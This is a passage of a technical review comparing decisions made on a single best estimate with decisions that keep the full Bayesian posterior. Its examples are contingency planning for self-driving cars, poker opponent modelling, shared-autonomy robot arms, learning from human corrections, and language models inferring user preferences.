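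Suppose a pedestrian is crossing the road and will probably keep going, but has a 10% chance of turning back. The penalty is 200 for hitting the pedestrian, 10 for stopping, and 2 for easing off the accelerator. A driver who eases off now will still have time to stop once the pedestrian's intention is clear.

| Plan | Cost if the pedestrian keeps going | Cost if the pedestrian turns back | Average cost |
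|---|---|---|---|
| Keep driving | 0 | 200 | 20 |
| Stop now | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Ease off, and stop only if necessary | 2 | 12 | 3 |

A driver who acts on the mode keeps driving. A driver who uses the whole posterior but assumes that the uncertainty will never resolve stops at once, because easing off only makes sense as preparation for a later choice. A contingency planner, who also anticipates new evidence, eases off. In this example, averaging over the posterior reduces the loss by 10, and anticipating new evidence reduces it by another 7.

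Peters and colleagues also include the pedestrian's reactions. The planner calculates a pair of paths for each possible intention, one for the car and one for the pedestrian, and requires the car's paths to be identical until the branching time. Among the paths that meet this condition, it minimises

Σ p(t) × (the car's cost if the pedestrian's intention is t).

If the branching time is immediate, the car's paths can differ from the start, so the driver must pick one intention and follow its path. If the branching time is at the end of the plan, there is only one path, which must be safe for every intention. The two simpler methods are therefore special cases of contingency planning.

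The calculation assumes that the car's belief stays the same until the branching time and then becomes certain, whereas real evidence arrives gradually. To estimate the branching time, Peters and colleagues calculate how long the car's belief would take to settle for each intention if the pedestrian followed the predicted path exactly. They use the longest of these times.

Peters and colleagues tested the planners in two scenarios, a pedestrian crossing the road and a car trying to overtake another that might change lanes. In each scenario, they ran simulations from 70 starting positions with five levels of randomness in human behaviour. Every planner that kept the distribution of intentions failed less than 1% of the time. A planner that used only the most probable intention failed significantly more often, as did one that expected everyone to continue at their current speed. In the examples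 they describe, the first observations pointed to the wrong intention, and the planner that used only the most probable intention committed to an unsafe path and hit the other person.

Averaging over intentions was enough to make the car safe, and anticipating new evidence made it more efficient. The planner that assumed its uncertainty would last braked heavily and waited, while the contingency planner kept moving at a lower cost. The size of this advantage depended on the branching time, which is when the planner expects to become certain. A version that always expected certainty after one step had higher costs than one that estimated the time, and a version given the true time did better than both.

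Contingency planning also requires a list of possible intentions, and the amount of calculation grows with the number of ways the other agents' intentions can combine. Three neighbouring cars with four possible intentions each give 64 combinations, whereas a point estimate leaves only one to plan for.

### Poker against an unknown opponent

Keeping the full posterior made almost no difference in an earlier poker experiment. *Bayes' Bluff* (Southey, Bowling and colleagues, 2005) compared three ways for a program to respond to an unknown opponent. Its posterior covers the opponent's strategies (the probabilities of folding, calling or raising in each situation), not the opponent's preferences. Ganzfried and Sun later proved that the best response to such a posterior is also the best response to the mean strategy, so the experiment compares the mean, the mode and a random draw from the posterior.

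The game was Leduc hold'em, a small version of poker with six cards, two rounds of betting and one private card for each player. At the start of each match, the program drew 1,000 strategies from a broad prior. After every hand, it reweighted them by how well they explained the opponent's play. If someone folded, the opponent's card stayed hidden, so the program added up the probabilities for every card the opponent could have held.

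Southey and colleagues ran 1,000 matches of 200 hands for each pairing. The three responses won similar amounts against opponents drawn from the prior. They also performed similarly against an opponent that played an equilibrium strategy, which no one can beat on average. The results were similar because one of the 1,000 strategies had almost all the probability within 20 hands, so the mean, the mode and a random draw were nearly identical.

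This certainty came partly from approximating the posterior with only 1,000 sampled strategies. If the best of them makes each hand 1.5 times as likely as the next best does, the odds between them reach 1.5²⁰, or about 3,300 to one, after 20 hands. But an opponent can play in infinitely many ways, and many strategies that the program never drew might fit just as well. Southey and colleagues note that a larger sample would reduce the effect. Their experiment shows that the choice of response matters little once the posterior is narrow, but not how much keeping a wide posterior would have helped.

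However, the response to the whole posterior did substantially worse than the other two when the opponent was a program that changed its play during the match. Southey and colleagues suggest that the posterior remained spread over several strategies, so the player using it tried to respond to all of them at once and exploited none. They draw no firm conclusion, because their model assumes that the opponent never changes. Still, the result suggests that averaging over hypotheses isn't always safer when all of them are wrong.

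That adaptive program, Vexbot, also shows the danger of estimating without a prior. It models opponents from the frequencies it has seen. After a run of bad luck, it can predict that an opponent will always have the winning hand and start folding almost every time. It then never sees the cards that would correct its model. In the small game, Vexbot won less than the three Bayesian players against opponents drawn from their prior. That prior was broad, but drawing opponents from it gave the Bayesian players the best possible conditions.

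In full-size Texas hold'em, which has about 10¹⁸ possible states, Southey and colleagues tested only the random draw. A best response to the whole posterior would have required much more computation. Over 280 matches, the random draw and Vexbot won similar amounts, though the random draw did slightly better late in the matches.

### Helping someone control a robot arm

In experiments with people, a method that achieves the goal faster may still give the user less of what they want. *Shared Autonomy via Hindsight Optimization for Teleoperation and Teaming* (Javdani, Admoni and colleagues, 2017) studied a robot arm that helps a user steer it with a joystick. The robot doesn't know which object the user wants to reach, but it can infer a distribution over the objects from the user's movements.

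A common approach is to predict a single goal and help only once the prediction is confident. Javdani and colleagues' robot starts to help immediately. For each possible goal g, it calculates the cost that would remain after an action a if the goal were known, and then minimises the average

Σ p(g) C_g(a).

If the hand is directly between two cups, no movement helps with both, so the robot leaves the choice to the user. If both cups are in front of the hand, moving forward helps with either. As in contingency planning, the calculation assumes that the uncertainty will soon disappear, in this case at the next step. It therefore assigns no value to acting to gain information. Javdani and colleagues consider this suitable because the user's steering provides information anyway.

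In a first study, ten people with experience in robotics picked up a canteen, a block and a cup with each method. When the robot used the whole distribution, they were faster (p = 0.006) and moved the joystick less (p = 0.021), but felt less in control (p = 0.007). One participant wrote of the robot in this mode, "I still don't like feeling it has a mind of its own". They also rated how much they would like to use each method on a scale from 1 to 7. The single prediction averaged 4.9 and the whole distribution 4.1, but this difference wasn't statistically significant.

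The second study used a harder task, positioning a fork above one of three bites of food. The joystick controlled only two of the arm's six directions of movement at a time, so people had to keep switching modes. Javdani and colleagues recruited 23 people and analysed the results of 22. They compared the two kinds of help with unaided control and with a fully automatic robot that chose the bite itself.

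| Measure | Whole distribution compared with single prediction |
|---|---|
| Success in picking up the chosen bite | Higher (p = 0.0498) |
| Time taken | Shorter (p < 0.001) |
| Mode switches | Fewer (p < 0.001) |
| Feeling of control | Lower (p < 0.001) |
| How much users liked it | More (p = 0.012) |
| Users' ranking of the methods | Higher (p = 0.006) |

The method that waited for a confident prediction helped for only 31% of the time, and took 29.4 seconds on average to reach its confidence threshold. By then, users had done the hardest part, turning the fork to face downwards. The method was no better than unaided control for success, speed or mode switches. The robot that used the whole distribution turned the fork straight away, because this helped with every bite.

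These studies overstate the benefit of keeping the posterior, because the single-prediction robot also waited until it was confident before acting on its best guess. Neither study included a robot that acted on the mode from the start by immediately moving towards the most probable bite. Such a robot would also have turned the fork early, and would have lost time only when it had to change direction.

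The users' ratings suggest that the robot's payoff function was incomplete. It measured the cost of reaching an object, but users also cared about being in control, and this mattered more when the task was easy. Some users who preferred the robot that acted on a single prediction kept steering against the one that averaged over goals, apparently because they wanted a different route. Averaging correctly over the user's goals can't make up for something the robot leaves out under every goal. The first report of the grasping study, *Shared Autonomy via Hindsight Optimization* (2015), proposed learning each user's costs for this reason.

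A third study separated the person's task from the robot's. Each of 28 participants tied ribbons around four boxes while a robot stamped them, and the two couldn't easily work on the same box. One robot guessed which box the person would choose, picked a different one as soon as it was 50% confident, and didn't reconsider until it had finished. Another kept updating a distribution over the person's choice. It spent less time within 8 cm of the person's hand than the first robot did (p < 0.05), and people spent less time waiting. But results for total time were mixed. Once a robot has settled on one goal, it can use a motion planner that finds a faster route.

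### Learning from corrections

A robot can also learn when its user pushes it onto a better path. Losey and O'Malley (2018), in *Including Uncertainty when Learning from Human Corrections*, describe a robot that carries coffee past a laptop and a table. The user pushes the arm away from the laptop, which also moves it away from the nearby table, so the robot can't tell whether the user cares about one or both.

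Earlier methods kept only the mode of the robot's beliefs. After each correction, they changed the estimated weight on each feature in proportion to how much the correction changed that feature. Losey and O'Malley replace this fixed learning rate with a Kalman filter, a standard method for tracking an uncertain quantity from noisy readings. The filter keeps a normal distribution over the weights, including how uncertain each weight is and how the errors in different weights are correlated.

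A simplified version shows why this matters even for a robot that acts only on its best estimate. Suppose the weights on passing over the laptop and the table each have a prior mean of 0 and a variance of 1. The first correction gives a reading of −2 for their sum, with an error variance of 0.5. The filter changes both means to −0.8, as does a method with a fixed learning rate of 0.4.

Next, the user corrects the robot in a room with only the laptop, which gives a reading of −2 for the laptop's weight alone.

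| | Laptop's weight | Table's weight |
|---|---|---|
| After the first correction, both methods | −0.80 | −0.80 |
| After the second, fixed learning rate | −1.28 | −0.80 |
| After the second, Kalman filter | −1.45 | −0.36 |

The filter recorded that only the sum was well known, so if the laptop explains more of the first push, the table must explain less. The other robot has lost this information, so it continues to avoid the table as firmly as before. A decision maker may need only the mean to choose an action, but discarding the rest of the posterior makes the next mean less accurate.

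The robot can also use the posterior to choose where to learn. In the simplified version, a second correction with both objects present would leave each weight with a variance of 0.56. With only the laptop present, the variance would be 0.27 for the laptop's weight and 0.45 for the table's. Losey and O'Malley's robot compares settings in this way before it receives the correction, and picks the one it expects to reduce its uncertainty the most. When no more corrections are available, it can avoid whatever it is still unsure about, which is a form of the penalty on spread.

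In simulations, Losey and O'Malley found that robots learned faster from corrections when they tracked and used their uncertainty. This could reflect better updates, better choices of setting, or both. The filter keeps a single bell curve, so it can't represent the belief that a user either loves or hates the table.

### How the effects compare

Most of these experiments measure different things, but we can compare them by whether the single estimate and the full posterior were based on the same evidence and beliefs.

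| Setting | With a single estimate | With the whole posterior | Other differences between the methods |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intersection, other car first | 0.78% collisions | 0.0% collisions | None in the inference |
| Intersection, robot car first | 2.24% collisions | 0.86% collisions | None in the inference |
| Pedestrian and overtaking | Significantly more failures | Under 1% failures | None in how beliefs were updated |
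| Leduc hold'em, fixed opponents | Similar winnings | Similar winnings | None in the inference |
| Feeding with a robot arm | Help for 31% of the time | Help throughout | The single-estimate robot waited until it was confident |

When the intersection planners used the same posterior, planning with all of it instead of a single estimate changed the collision rate by at most 1.4 percentage points. When the robot car arrived first, this was still a relative reduction of more than 60%. The larger effects in the same experiment, of up to 17 points, came from replacing a method that used a single estimate and also had no prior. Comparing the full posterior only with maximum likelihood can therefore make a benefit of the prior look like a benefit of keeping the whole posterior.

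The poker and driving results differ mainly because the evidence arrived at different times. The poker program's posterior narrowed within 20 hands of a 200-hand match, so little uncertainty remained for the other 90% of the match. The robot car had to commit while both intentions were still plausible. Earlier simulations of robots that could defer to a human found a starker difference between using the mode and using the full posterior, since robots using the mode never deferred. But those simulations measured only the robots' decisions, not how much payoff the decisions lost.

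### Language models and a user's preferences

A language model that recommends holidays over several conversations faces the same problem as the travel agent. *Can Language Models Perform Implicit Bayesian Inference Over User Preference States?* (2024) examines whether such models do this kind of inference without being built for it. Later papers that try to train models to reason with probabilities include *Bayesian Teaching Enables Probabilistic Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Qiu, Sha and colleagues, 2026) and *Bayesian Fine-tuning Yields Language Models that are as Bayesian as their Beliefs Allow* (2026).

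Good predictions of a user's choices don't by themselves show that a model keeps a distribution over the user's preferences. Suppose a client is equally likely to be a coast-lover or a mountain-lover, and has chosen the coast once. A model that keeps only the mode and one that keeps the full posterior will both predict that she will choose the coast again. But the first should give this a probability of 73%, and the second 0.73 × 0.73 + 0.27 × 0.27, or 61%, rising to 71% after three choices of the coast. After the first choice, the model that keeps only the mode should also book the coast, while the one that keeps the full posterior should book the lake.

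Neither test would detect a model that keeps only the mean utilities, because it would also predict a 61% chance and book the lake. But if asking the client which type she is slightly reduced utility, only a model with the full posterior would ask.
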